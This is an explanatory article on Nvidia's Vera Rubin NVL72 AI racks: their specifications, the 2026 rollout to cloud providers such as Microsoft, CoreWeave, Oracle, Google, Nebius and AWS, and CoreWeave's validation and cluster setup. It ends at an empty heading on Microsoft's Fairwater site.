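# The first Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 racks at cloud providers, June to December 2026

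## What is a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and what counts as deploying one?

Vera Rubin NVL72 is a computer the size of a tall cabinet, built for training and running large AI models. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, launched it in January 2026 and named it after the astronomer Vera Rubin. It succeeds the Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, which Nvidia sold as GB200 and later GB300. Many AI companies rent such machines from cloud companies, which buy the racks and install them in their own data centres.

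Cloud companies received the first systems around 1 June 2026. Since then, Nvidia and its partners have described racks as "running", "arriving" and "available". They have used these words for stages ranging from a single rack under test to a service that anyone with an account can order.

### Inside the rack

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. GPUs were first used to draw images in video games and now do most of the arithmetic in AI. A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor that runs the surrounding software and sends work to the GPUs. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, grouped in units of two GPUs and one CPU that Nvidia calls superchips.

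Each GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of its own memory, or about 20.7 terabytes (TB) across the rack. The memory is HBM4, the fourth generation of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Each GPU has eight stacks and can access them at 19.2 TB per second, enough to read all 288 GB in 15 milliseconds.

The GPUs exchange data over sixth-generation NVLink, Nvidia's fastest type of link. All 72 belong to one NVLink domain, so any GPU can reach any other over NVLink. Each GPU has 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, for a total of 216 TB/s across the rack. Traffic between racks uses the scale-out network, where each GPU has 0.45 TB/s, about a seventh as much.

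Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* put the power rating of a Rubin GPU at 2.3 kilowatts, up from an earlier 1.8. At that rating, the 72 GPUs would draw about 166 kilowatts, before counting the CPUs and switches. This produces a lot of heat in a small space, so the rack uses liquid cooling. The liquid can enter the rack at up to 45°C, a limit deliberately set high so that outdoor air can cool the liquid. Nvidia explains on its blog that a data centre can then do without chillers, the refrigeration machines that would otherwise do the cooling.

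Older descriptions of the rack give different speeds because Nvidia changed its published specifications in October 2026. Amir (2026) reported the change for TechRadar in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The earlier figures below are from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, except the scale-out network figure, which is from PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian report on the change.

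| Bandwidth | Earlier figure | Current figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −12.7% |
| Memory, whole rack | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | −11.4% |
| NVLink, per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s | −16.7% |
| NVLink, whole rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s | −16.9% |
| Scale-out network, whole rack | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | +12.5% |

The rack's memory capacity and computing power stayed the same. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), Nvidia told the news site Wccftech that the old numbers were preliminary design targets and that the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. Nvidia added that outside benchmarks had always used machines at production specifications, so their results remain valid. Much of what companies published before October, including Nvidia's own July posts, still gives the 260 TB/s figure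 for the same rack.

The NVL72 is one of five rack types in Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which Nvidia (2026) described in March. There are four others, one each for Vera CPUs alone, Groq 3 LPX chips that speed up generating a model's answers, BlueField-4 STX storage for the working data of long AI sessions, and Spectrum-6 switches for the scale-out network. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains how the storage works.

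This affects the count because a company can truthfully announce "Vera Rubin" equipment without having an NVL72. For example, the cloud company DeepInfra published benchmarks of the Vera CPU in July.

### Why large models gain from one 72-GPU domain

A large language model does not fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up 500 GB even at four bits per parameter, and it needs more memory for each user's conversation. Operators therefore spread the model over many GPUs, which have to exchange intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes.

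The exchange is heaviest in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model often used as a benchmark. Many of the largest models share this design. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In each layer that contains experts, a small routing component picks the experts for the token. The GPU that holds the token's current state sends it to the GPUs that hold those experts, which do their part of the calculation and return the results to be combined. When many users' tokens are in progress at once, nearly every GPU is sending data to nearly every other.

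A model generates its answer one token at a time, so delays in these exchanges add up. Within one domain, every exchange runs over NVLink. If the experts are spread across two racks, some of the traffic moves to the scale-out network, which has about a seventh of the bandwidth. A model small enough to fit on one GPU gains little from the faster NVLink connections.

Nvidia has written that NVLink 6 "removes that constraint" and makes the rack behave as one accelerator. "Loosens" would be safer, because the claim rested on the 260 TB/s figure that Nvidia later cut. The Blackwell racks already had a 72-GPU domain, and the change is that the links are faster. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack scale AI architecture* gives 1.8 TB/s per GPU for Blackwell, so the new links are about 1.7 times as fast, short of the doubling Nvidia promised at launch.

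### What the 3.6 exaflops figure measures

Nvidia's headline figure for the rack's computing power is 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 billion billion arithmetic operations per second. That is 72 times the 50 petaflops (50 million billion operations per second) Nvidia gives for one GPU. The figure applies to inference, which means running a finished model, using NVFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. Nvidia marks it in a footnote as a "sparse" specification.

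Four bits can represent only 16 values, but many models still work acceptably when small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. Using shorter numbers lets a chip do far more operations per second.

In earlier Nvidia chips, sparsity meant that two of every four numbers in a block were zero and the hardware skipped them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, says Rubin replaces this scheme with a new version of a component called the Transformer Engine. It says the chip does 35 petaflops of ordinary, "dense" four-bit arithmetic, and that Nvidia claims an "effective" 50 with the new engine. The dense figure for the rack is 2,520 petaflops, and Nvidia uses that figure for training.

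Comparisons with the previous generation also depend on which figure is used. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that a Rubin GPU has five times the performance of a Blackwell GPU for inference and 3.5 times for training.

The rack's rated speed falls steeply at higher precision, to 1,260 petaflops at eight bits, 288 at sixteen and 2.4 at 64. The 64-bit figure, a 1,500th of the headline one, is the relevant comparison with scientific supercomputers because their rankings usually use that precision. An NVL72 is therefore much slower at 64-bit work than an "exascale" supercomputer, even though both have ratings in exaflops. All of these figures are peak rates. A rack's useful output depends heavily on memory and link speeds, so operators prefer measures such as tokens per second per megawatt.

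### Who rents out the racks, and in what form

Two kinds of cloud company buy these racks. The hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) are the largest general clouds, and they rent out storage, databases and ordinary servers alongside AI hardware. They also run their own products in the same data centres, so they may never offer a particular rack for rent. Specialist AI clouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, mainly rent out AI computing.

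Cloud providers can build different clusters from the same type of rack. Google connects its racks with Virgo, a network it designed, while CoreWeave uses Nvidia's Spectrum-X switches.

A customer rents an instance, which is a unit of computing with a product name, a fixed set of hardware and usually a price. Google's instance built on the NVL72 is called A5X. An instance is not necessarily a whole rack, and a large customer may rent thousands of instances.

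A5X is a bare-metal instance, which means the customer's software runs directly on the hardware. Most cloud servers instead have a layer of software that divides the physical machine into several virtual ones and keeps their users apart. Without that layer, the cloud provider still has to keep customers away from each other's data. In an NVL72, the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles networking, can do part of that job. Nvidia (2026) says it has built-in isolation between tenants that puts no load on the main CPUs.

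A cloud provider can name an instance long before anyone can rent it. Google announced A5X at its Cloud Next conference, and in July Nvidia was still reporting on the "first" one, which a single startup had.

### The stages between factory and customer

A new rack passes through roughly seven stages. Each cloud goes through the later ones separately, often site by site.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence that a system has reached it |
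|---|---|---|
| Sample | The chip factory returns the first chips to Nvidia | Nvidia shows the chips or confirms that its labs have them |
| Bring-up | Engineers power on a full system and get its parts to work together | A named operator reports a running rack |
| Validation | The operator tests the system until it judges it fit for customers' work | The operator reports completed tests, preferably with results |
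| Volume shipment | Factories send out finished racks in quantity | Nvidia or buyers report shipments already made |
| Early access | Selected customers use the system | A named customer describes its work on it |
| General availability | The cloud formally offers the service to all its customers | The cloud's own release notes or documentation give that status |
| Use at scale | Customers run sustained work across many racks | A customer or cloud gives the number of GPUs in use and the work they do |

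The table omits "production" because Nvidia has used the word for several of these stages. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the Rubin GPUs were back in the labs. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* took this to mean the first samples from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* reported that Huang announced "full production" at the CES trade show in January 2026. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* reported from the same event that Nvidia was still bringing up systems in its own labs. In March Nvidia said the platform's seven chips were in "full production". On 31 May the platform was "ramping into full production", with production shipments due to start in the autumn. According to TecStudio, Nvidia did not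 confirm until late October that the NVL72 was in full production and had been shipping to customers since the previous week.

These statements are compatible if the early ones are about chips and the later ones are about finished racks, since packaging, assembly and testing come in between. None of the first three is evidence that a cloud had a rack. The stages can also overlap. Clouds were running racks in July, months before the production shipments Nvidia had scheduled for the autumn, so the July racks were presumably early units.

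Cloud providers also use "validated" to mean different things. In January 2026 Microsoft wrote of its cloud's "proven readiness" for Rubin and said it had already "integrated and validated similar memory extension behaviors". It was describing preparation with other hardware, while Nvidia was still bringing up its own systems. CoreWeave made a much stronger claim in July, saying it had brought up and validated an actual Vera Rubin NVL72, and it published a benchmark result from that rack.

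Nebius was less far along that month. Nvidia reported that Nebius had received its first system, in Finland, which establishes that one machine was delivered. Nvidia also wrote that Nebius "got early access", but here the phrase means that Nebius could check the system before customers used it.

The clearest example from July of early access in the usual sense is Ineffable Intelligence, the London startup that had the first A5X instance. Its cofounder Lasse Espeholt said the company was up and running almost immediately and was "already testing infra". So a customer was using the machine, but he described testing, which is well short of a completed training run.

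Each cloud provider decides when to declare the racks generally available. Nvidia's product page is labelled "Available Now", but the offer below the label is to contact sales about getting a rack. Even after a cloud provider formally launches the racks, a new customer may not be able to get one.

Claims about scale are often design limits or plans. Nvidia has written that A5X clusters can grow to tens of thousands of GPUs at one site and nearly a million across several, which describes what the network can support. Nvidia is also working with the Japanese company Noetra on a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 382 racks. Those racks count as deployed only once Noetra or Nvidia reports them installed and running.

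## Which cloud providers received racks first, and when?

Microsoft was the first cloud company to announce that it had a rack, on 13 March 2026, when the rack was still in a laboratory. CoreWeave followed on 1 June, Oracle on 10 June, and Google Cloud and Nebius in July. Amazon Web Services (AWS) got its racks before 1 December, probably in the autumn.

These are announcement dates. None of the companies published the day a rack arrived, so each company must have had one by the date given but may have received it earlier.

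### Samples in February, a laboratory rack in March

Nvidia shipped its first Vera Rubin samples to customers in the last week of February. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors about the shipments on 25 February and said production shipments were on track for the second half of the year, Tom's Hardware reported. "Samples" can mean loose chips, circuit boards or whole racks.

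Williams, in *Nvidia Vera Rubin GPU samples ship to customers ahead of 2026 ramp*, explained that a sample shipment typically means the maker has frozen its main performance and power targets and customers can start qualification, the testing they do before deploying hardware widely. Nvidia's published figures were less settled than that suggests, since it cut several in October.

Sixteen days after Kress spoke, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was the "first cloud to bring up an NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 system for validation". Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted the same claim on X. Converge Digest's *Microsoft Brings Up First NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 System* reported that the system was in Microsoft's cloud infrastructure. On 16 March, Microsoft (2026) specified that it had powered on the rack "in our labs" and planned to move NVL72s into its Azure cloud data centres over the next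 few months.

It is unclear when Azure received its first rack. On 21 July, Nvidia listed Azure among the clouds where racks were running. About a week later, Nadella told investors that Azure would be among the first to deploy Vera Rubin and a rival rack from AMD, according to Sina's *贵了40%也要买！微软两头下注* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call. The future tense is odd if Azure already had working racks. Perhaps the machines running in July were still test units, and Nadella meant deployment for customers.

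The first clear evidence of racks at a Microsoft data centre is a set of photographs that Nadella posted on X on 21 August, a date taken from the timestamp encoded in the post's ID. ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), a Russian report, describes them as showing NVL72 systems being delivered and unpacked. In January, Microsoft had named its Fairwater site in Wisconsin as a destination, but ServerNews did not identify the data centre in the photographs. By 19 November the racks were "running in Azure data centers", according to Salvator's (2026) post on Nvidia's blog, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*.

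### CoreWeave and Oracle in June

Around 31 May, during the Computex trade show in Taipei, Dell confirmed that it was shipping NVL72 racks, which it builds as the PowerEdge XE9812, to CoreWeave. Converge Digest reported that Jensen Huang mentioned the shipment at the show, and that CoreWeave already had a "fully working" system online. On 1 June CoreWeave (2026) announced that it had finished validating the whole rack.

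Installing and testing a rack takes more than a day, so CoreWeave's must have arrived some time before Dell's announcement, though it is unclear how long before. Nvidia later wrote of "months of co-engineering work" with CoreWeave, but much of that could have happened before delivery.

CoreWeave did not name the site either. Its press release came from Livingston, New Jersey, but the company has its headquarters there, so this is not evidence of where the rack is. In *The World’s Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin NVL72*, Mujtaba describes a CoreWeave video of the delivery, in which three or four people moved the machine from the truck into the building.

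Oracle's first rack also became public through photographs, which Mahesh Thiagarajan, an executive vice-president at Oracle's cloud business, posted on X. The post's ID number dates it to 10 June. Oracle was then still working with Nvidia to get the system ready for commercial use, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 stigao u Oracle i CoreWeave* (2026), a Serbian news report.

Mujtaba calls CoreWeave's machine "the second system", after Oracle's. That is probably the order in which the pictures appeared, since CoreWeave had announced a working, tested rack nine days before Thiagarajan's post, and Microsoft had announced its own in March.

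The first Vera CPU systems, which Nvidia delivered in May, were standalone servers and are easy to confuse with the NVL72 racks. Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice-president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, carried them by hand to Oracle and to the AI labs Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Nvidia (2026) publicised the visits widely.

### Nvidia's list of 21 July

Nvidia's statement of 21 July was the first to list several clouds together, naming four where racks were running: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. Mitchell (2026) gave the same four names on 22 July in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*. The version of the statement now on Nvidia's blog also lists Nebius, which Nvidia must have added later, so anyone who reads only that version could date Nebius's rack a few days too early.

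In a separate entry, Nvidia said Nebius had "recently" received its first rack at its site in Finland, and called it the first of many. The entry is dated "Tuesday, July 24", but 24 July 2026 was a Friday. If the weekday is right, the entry is probably from 28 July, because Nebius was not yet on Mitchell's list on the 22nd. Either way, the rack had arrived by late July.

The only evidence for Google is the list and the A5X instance that Ineffable Intelligence was already using on 21 July. Google must have received the hardware earlier, because it had to install the rack and connect it to its network before a customer could use it. Neither company gave a delivery date or a site.

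The word "running" gives no number of racks, and most of the early announcements concern a single system.

Nvidia also described the French AI company Mistral as one of the partners "deploying" Vera Rubin. Mistral had agreed to add thousands of Rubin GPUs to its capacity, but it was not on the list of companies with running racks, so its deployment was still only planned in July.

Nscale, a British specialist cloud, switched on its first NVL72 systems in November. They were also built by Dell, and Nscale expected further deployments in the coming months. Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system* noted that Nscale did not say which of its sites had them.

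### When did AWS receive its racks?

Neither AWS nor Nvidia published a date for AWS's first rack, and neither version of the July list included AWS. The first reported delivery to AWS was much less than a rack. Nvidia wrote on 27 August that AWS had received its first Vera CPU server and, separately, its first "Vera Rubin GPU", which Buck had rolled past the glass domes of Amazon's Seattle headquarters.

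AWS opened its Vera Rubin service, which included NVL72 systems, to all customers on 1 December (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*). It must have received racks early enough to install and test them before then. If the GPU hand-delivered in Seattle was AWS's first, the racks arrived between September and November. That is the most likely timing, but hand deliveries are publicity events, and AWS engineers may have had access to test hardware earlier.

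The table gives the earliest public evidence for each provider. Microsoft has two rows because its laboratory rack came months before the first visible delivery to one of its data centres.

| Provider | Date in 2026 | Site | What the provider had | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13 March | Microsoft's labs | One system, powered on for validation | Microsoft |
| CoreWeave | 1 June; Dell confirmed shipment around 31 May | Undisclosed | One Dell-built rack, with validation complete | CoreWeave |
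| Oracle | 10 June | Undisclosed | First rack, in preparation for commercial use | *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 stigao u Oracle i CoreWeave* |
| Google Cloud | 21 July | Undisclosed | Running hardware, with one startup using the first A5X instance | Nvidia |
| Nebius | About 24 July | Finland | First system | Nvidia |
| Microsoft | 21 August | A data centre, not named | Several racks, delivered and unpacked | ServerNews |
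| Nscale | November | Undisclosed | First Dell-built systems, switched on | Telecompaper |
| AWS | By 1 December | Undisclosed | Racks in a service open to all customers | Buck |

### Was Microsoft or CoreWeave first?

Microsoft and CoreWeave both claim the first bring-up. In March, Microsoft claimed to be the first cloud to bring up a system "for validation". Eleven weeks later, in June, CoreWeave issued a press release headlined "Industry-First Bring-Up and Validation", which calls the company the "first AI cloud provider to stand up a fully validated and operational" NVL72.

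The two companies' claims might be reconciled if Microsoft had sample hardware and CoreWeave had the finished product. Microsoft's rack was almost certainly a sample, or built from samples, because Nvidia had shipped the first samples less than three weeks earlier. CoreWeave's looks more like a product, since Dell sells it under a model name. But Dell delivered it months before the autumn date Nvidia had set for production shipments, so it was also an early unit. Neither company based its claim on this distinction, which does little to settle who was first.

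Microsoft announced that its rack was "for validation", which means that the tests lay ahead. ERP Today's *Microsoft Begins Validating NVIDIA AI Supercomputer, Signaling Hyperscaler Shift for ERP Workloads* interpreted the announcement the same way. CoreWeave reported that it had completed "rigorous system-level validation" of the entire rack, though it decided for itself which tests a rack had to pass. CoreWeave is therefore ahead in public reports, but Microsoft could have finished its own tests before June without announcing it.

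That leaves the bring-up, and here I think CoreWeave's headline is wrong as written.

Microsoft had powered on an NVL72 in March, and Nvidia had been bringing up systems in its own labs in January. The claim can be true only in the narrower wording of the press release's text, and only if "AI cloud provider" means a specialist and excludes Microsoft. Michael Dell's remark in the same release that the two companies had brought up "the first" NVL72 rack has the same problem.

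Both companies later changed their wording. Within three days, Microsoft changed "first cloud" to "first hyperscale cloud". Later in June, CoreWeave wrote that it was the first cloud provider to "validate and successfully run diagnostics on" the rack. That wording omits the bring-up, but the introduction to the same post includes it. Nvidia, which supplies both companies, called CoreWeave the first "AI cloud" to bring up and validate the system. On the public evidence, Microsoft was the first cloud provider to power on a rack, and CoreWeave was the first to report one that had passed its tests.

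### What did Nvidia mean by "production"?

Nvidia announced in January, in March and again at the end of May that Vera Rubin was in production. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* pointed out the two earlier announcements.

In January, Nvidia said that Rubin "systems" were in production and that broader deployment would follow in the second half of the year, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Signals Azure Datacenter Readiness for NVIDIA Rubin Platform* (2026). This must have referred to an early step, probably chip production, because customers did not get even samples until late February. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Squashes Vera Rubin Rumors, First Shipments Rolling Out In July* cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily that TSMC had begun mass production of the Vera Rubin chips early in the year. The March statement was explicitly about the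 platform's seven chips.

On 31 May Nvidia went further, writing that Taiwan's server makers were manufacturing Vera Rubin-based systems "at scale" and naming 29 companies as in "full-scale production". Some of them, such as MinIO and Nutanix, are known for software and do not assemble NVL72 racks, so "full-scale production" must cover everything that goes into or around the platform, including storage and the other rack types.

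Economic Daily, citing unnamed industry sources, reported in May that Nvidia had settled the production version with its manufacturers and that trial production would start in June. In trial production, a factory makes a small batch to find faults in the product and the assembly line before building in quantity. If the report was right, trial production of the NVL72 had not yet started when Nvidia wrote of manufacturing at scale.

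In July Nvidia was still "ramping into full production". On 25 August it announced full production of the NVL72 combined with Groq 3 LPX, its rack for generating answers faster (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference*). The company's October statement, reported by TecStudio, is the most useful for dating the racks because Nvidia tied production to shipments that had already begun.

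### Did the racks arrive late?

Rumours of changes to the design and specifications circulated in the spring, and Mujtaba compared them with the stories that preceded the Blackwell servers. He wrote in his headline that Nvidia was "squashing" the rumours, but he quoted no reply from the company. Mujtaba inferred from Economic Daily's schedule that the rumours were false or out of date, which was premature, at least for the specifications, because Nvidia lowered its published memory and NVLink speeds in October. The article also gives the price of one rack as about $180 million, or $2.5 million per GPU, which is surely a mistake.

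Economic Daily expected shipments to Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to begin in July, with mass shipments possible as early as the third quarter. Microsoft, Google and Oracle all had running racks by 21 July, although Microsoft and Oracle had received their first ones before July. The forecast fits Amazon poorly, since the only delivery Nvidia reported there before September was the server and GPU in Seattle. Meta mostly buys such machines for its own use, so a delivery to Meta might not have appeared in any cloud provider's announcements.

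The July date also seems to contradict Nvidia's plan for production shipments in the autumn. Both can be true if the racks that left the factories in July were early test units that Nvidia did not count as production. The newspaper's sources may also have been optimistic about the volume.

There is little sign that Nvidia fell behind its own schedule. In February Kress promised production shipments in the second half of the year, in May Nvidia narrowed this to the autumn, and in October it confirmed that the racks were shipping. The only date it may have missed comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*, which reported that first shipments would come by the third quarter of 2026. If that meant the calendar quarter, which ended on 30 September, October shipments would have been a few weeks late. But Nvidia's third financial quarter runs roughly from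 August to late October, so the racks were just in time if Nvidia meant its own quarters.

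## What has to happen before a delivered rack can be rented?

A cloud provider has to connect the rack to power and cooling, test it individually, link it to other racks, and set up the software that keeps customers apart and assigns their jobs to GPUs. Suppliers' figures suggest this takes days or weeks. CoreWeave took about three months to go from one validated rack to its first customer's cluster, but it probably spent much of that time waiting for more racks.

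CoreWeave is the best-documented case, but nearly all the detail comes from the company, its suppliers or coverage it sponsored. These sources are better evidence of what the steps are than of how smoothly they went.

### Preparing the rack and the building

Some of the work comes before delivery. CoreWeave has staff working inside Dell's factory, according to an interview with Jacob Yundt, who runs CoreWeave's hardware design (Gayton, 2026, *Dell and CoreWeave focus on AI infrastructure reliability*). Yundt said the two companies settle firmware, mechanical changes and site requirements before the first rack is built. GPUs, network cards, switches and power supplies each have their own firmware, the low-level software stored in the component. If the versions do not match, a part with no defect may run slowly or fail to start.

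Dell also now runs some of its tests earlier in assembly. Sarat Krishnan, an engineering director at Dell, called this "pushing your risk to the left", meaning earlier in the project. Replacing a faulty part is much cheaper before workers install it in a server and the server in a rack.

The building has to supply each rack with far more power than older data centres did. One rack draws over 200 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (2026). In theCUBE Research's *CoreWeave's Vera Rubin Bet Shows AI Infrastructure Is Becoming a Full-Stack Game*, CoreWeave's chief technology officer, Peter Salanki, put it at up to 250 kilowatts, compared with about 16 for racks common several years ago. An older building may have room for the rack but lack the wiring and cooling to run it.

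Krishnan said that some buildings bring coolant in from above and others from below, and that their power cables vary in size. Dell makes its racks modular so that it can adapt them to each site.

Dell also sells a cooling unit for the NVL72 that can remove more than 220 kilowatts of heat. Dell says the unit accepts building water at up to 40°C, which is below Nvidia's 45°C limit for liquid entering the rack. The limits are compatible because the liquid on the rack's side of a heat exchanger is always a little warmer than the water cooling it.

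### Connecting power and coolant

In the racks Nvidia showed to journalists in July, coolant entered through a large pipe at the top and left at the bottom. Each tray of chips connects to the coolant loop automatically when a technician slides it in. The trays have no fans, so the liquid has to cool every hot part. Even the Micron storage drives in CoreWeave's rack are liquid-cooled.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the rack powers on 47 minutes after the truck arrives. That is plausible for a prepared site with a trained crew, but it doesn't include testing the chips.

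The main dangers at this stage are leaks and poor coolant flow, which can make chips overheat. CoreWeave controls the flow with Valvey, a set of motorised valves and sensors on each rack that also measures temperature and pressure and detects leaks. Chen Goldberg, CoreWeave's head of product and engineering, said the company can operate a single valve in under a second when it detects a leak. The claim appears in SiliconANGLE's *Powering AI agents* (2026), part of the coverage CoreWeave sponsored.

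Valvey also helps with repairs. Several racks often share one coolant distribution unit, which circulates the coolant and removes its heat. Because each rack has its own valve, CoreWeave can drain and service one rack while the others keep running.

Racky is a control box at the top of the rack. It collects readings from the power, cooling and environmental sensors and sends commands to Valvey. Salanki said it also takes in data from the GPUs and from the building's management system. An engineer who sees a GPU getting hotter can then check whether the coolant flow has dropped or the chip is at fault.

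Two more layers of software sit above these devices. The Rack LifeCycle Controller runs multi-step procedures, such as taking a rack out of service. Mission Control covers the whole fleet, and CoreWeave says it automates deployment "from install to discovery". Discovery presumably means finding the newly installed machines and adding them to the software's inventory.

### What L11 diagnostics check

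Server makers number the stages of assembly and testing. L11 means one complete, working rack, and L12 means a working cluster of racks. According to PulseAugur's *SemiAnalysis explains L11 diags for server rack readiness*, a machine-written summary of a SemiAnalysis post, the L11 diagnostics cover everything from software configuration to hardware burn-in. Burn-in means running the parts hard for long enough that weak ones fail before a customer uses the rack.

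Nvidia supplied such tests for the previous generation too. Its *Collateral References* lists L11 diagnostics for partners that build or run GB200 racks.

Nvidia's public instructions for that generation describe some of the basic checks. An engineer first confirms that each GPU has registered with the NVLink network, then checks that all 18 of the GPU's links to the switch trays are active at 50 GB/s each. If one link failed, the GPU would still work but would lose about 6% of its NVLink bandwidth. Other GPUs working on the same model would often have to wait for it, which could slow the whole rack.

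Parts that pass their own tests may still fail when they are combined. Harshdeep Banwait, a director of product at CoreWeave, told SiliconANGLE that the hardest part of the work was checking that the Vera CPUs worked with the Rubin GPUs, the ConnectX network cards and the BlueField-4 processors. In a later post, CoreWeave wrote that it had verified the rack's power, cooling, networking and compute. Neither account lists the individual tests or the results needed to pass them.

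### Did CoreWeave validate its rack in one day?

According to reports such as Mentat's *Six hours off the truck*, an article on a news-digest site, a Dell truck delivered the rack on 31 May, and the rack had passed Nvidia's diagnostics by the next morning. Mentat put the time from delivery to validation at about six and a half hours. It also wrote that the rack must pass a 147-hour stress test before it carries customers' work.

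A 147-hour test lasts six days and three hours. If it had started on 31 May, it would have finished on 6 June at the earliest, but CoreWeave announced on 1 June that validation was complete.

The most likely explanation is that 31 May was only the date of Dell's announcement. CoreWeave was already calling the rack "fully working" when Converge Digest reported the shipment, and Dell called it the first "working" one in a post that Stocktwits quoted. *CoreWeave Validates Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack for Production Deployment* (Miller, 2026) gave a less precise delivery date of "around the end of May".

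Mentat seems to have taken the six and a half hours from a general Dell claim, so the figure probably does not describe this rack. Dell advertises that its racks can be running workloads in a customer's data centre in "just over six hours", based on a study it commissioned from the testing company Principled Technologies. The study dates from April 2026, before Dell announced CoreWeave's rack.

It is less clear when the 147-hour test took place, or whether it had taken place by 1 June. There are three possibilities:

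- CoreWeave ran it on site before the announcement. The test must then have started by about 26 May, with the rack already installed.
- Dell ran it at the factory, where it says it tests every rack from end to end.
- The test was still to come, as Mentat assumed. "Validated" would then mean only that the rack had passed L11 and some shorter tests.

Miller reported that the rack passed L11 and then "further tests", which fits the first possibility best but does not rule out the others. CoreWeave did not mention L11 or a 147-hour test in its announcement. It said it had completed system-level validation of the whole rack "on CoreWeave Cloud", but did not name a site or give an arrival date. CoreWeave has therefore confirmed that it had finished its own validation by 1 June, but nothing it has said supports the one-day timetable.

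### Joining racks into a cluster

A rack that passes L11 can still cause problems in a cluster. CoreWeave's *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production* argues that GPUs with power and cooling are not ready for customers, because computing, networking, storage and scheduling have to work together for weeks at a time. Some faults appear only when many racks run at once. For example, a badly seated optical cable may work under a light load but lose data under a heavy one.

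CoreWeave is one of the first cloud providers to connect its racks with Nvidia's Spectrum-X SN6600, a liquid-cooled Ethernet switch. Each switch has 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second, for a total of 102.4 terabits per second. CoreWeave puts the switches in separate racks. Nvidia gives the capacity of each rack as 1.64 petabits per second, which works out to 16 switches.

The clusters need this many switches because each GPU gets 1.6 Tb/s of network bandwidth. The 72 GPUs in one NVL72 can therefore send about 115 Tb/s, more than a single switch can handle. CoreWeave arranges the switches in two tiers. Racks connect to the lower tier, and the upper tier links the lower switches together, with enough capacity for every GPU to send at full speed.

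The design also divides the network into several parallel "planes", each with its own switches. If a switch fails, the GPUs connected to it lose some bandwidth but can still communicate through the other planes.

CoreWeave's press release puts the limit of this design at "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", while its technical post puts it at over 120,000, or about 1,670 racks. Neither figure is the size of a cluster that CoreWeave had built. CoreWeave also says that InfiniBand, which Nvidia sells as an alternative to Ethernet, remains the default for most of its deployments, so many of its Vera Rubin customers may never use the SN6600.

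### Keeping customers apart and placing their jobs

CoreWeave rents out bare-metal machines, so customers control the software on the main CPUs and could switch off any security rules that ran there. CoreWeave therefore relies on the separate BlueField-4 processors to keep one customer's machine from reaching another's data. CoreWeave described this protection in its June announcement but gave no test results.

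Bare metal also makes repairs harder. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* explains that a provider can start a virtual machine quickly because the operating system underneath stays the same between tenants. Nebius and Crusoe, another specialist cloud, use virtual machines partly for this reason. CoreWeave has to prepare the physical machine each time, so it wrote software to set up new machines and replace broken ones automatically.

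Mission Control runs that process. It also looks for stragglers, GPUs that work but are slow enough to delay a job. One of its dashboards shows how many GPUs are healthy and how many racks are ready to take jobs, which matters more for rental than how many racks are on site.

The last thing to set up is the scheduler, the software that decides which GPUs run which job. Suppose a customer wants 72 GPUs and the scheduler takes 36 from each of two racks. Each GPU then has 35 of the others in its own rack and 36 in the other rack, so if they all exchange data equally, just over half the traffic crosses the slower network between racks. The job would run without errors, but the customer would lose much of the benefit of renting an NVL72.

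CoreWeave's scheduling software tracks which GPUs share a rack and keeps a job inside one NVLink domain where possible. It is also designed to prevent fragmentation, in which small jobs occupy a few GPUs in every rack and leave no rack free for a large job.

Customers can also run their own tests. At CoreWeave's ARENA laboratory, they can try their models on the same hardware and software they would later rent.

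### Microsoft's approach at Fairwater

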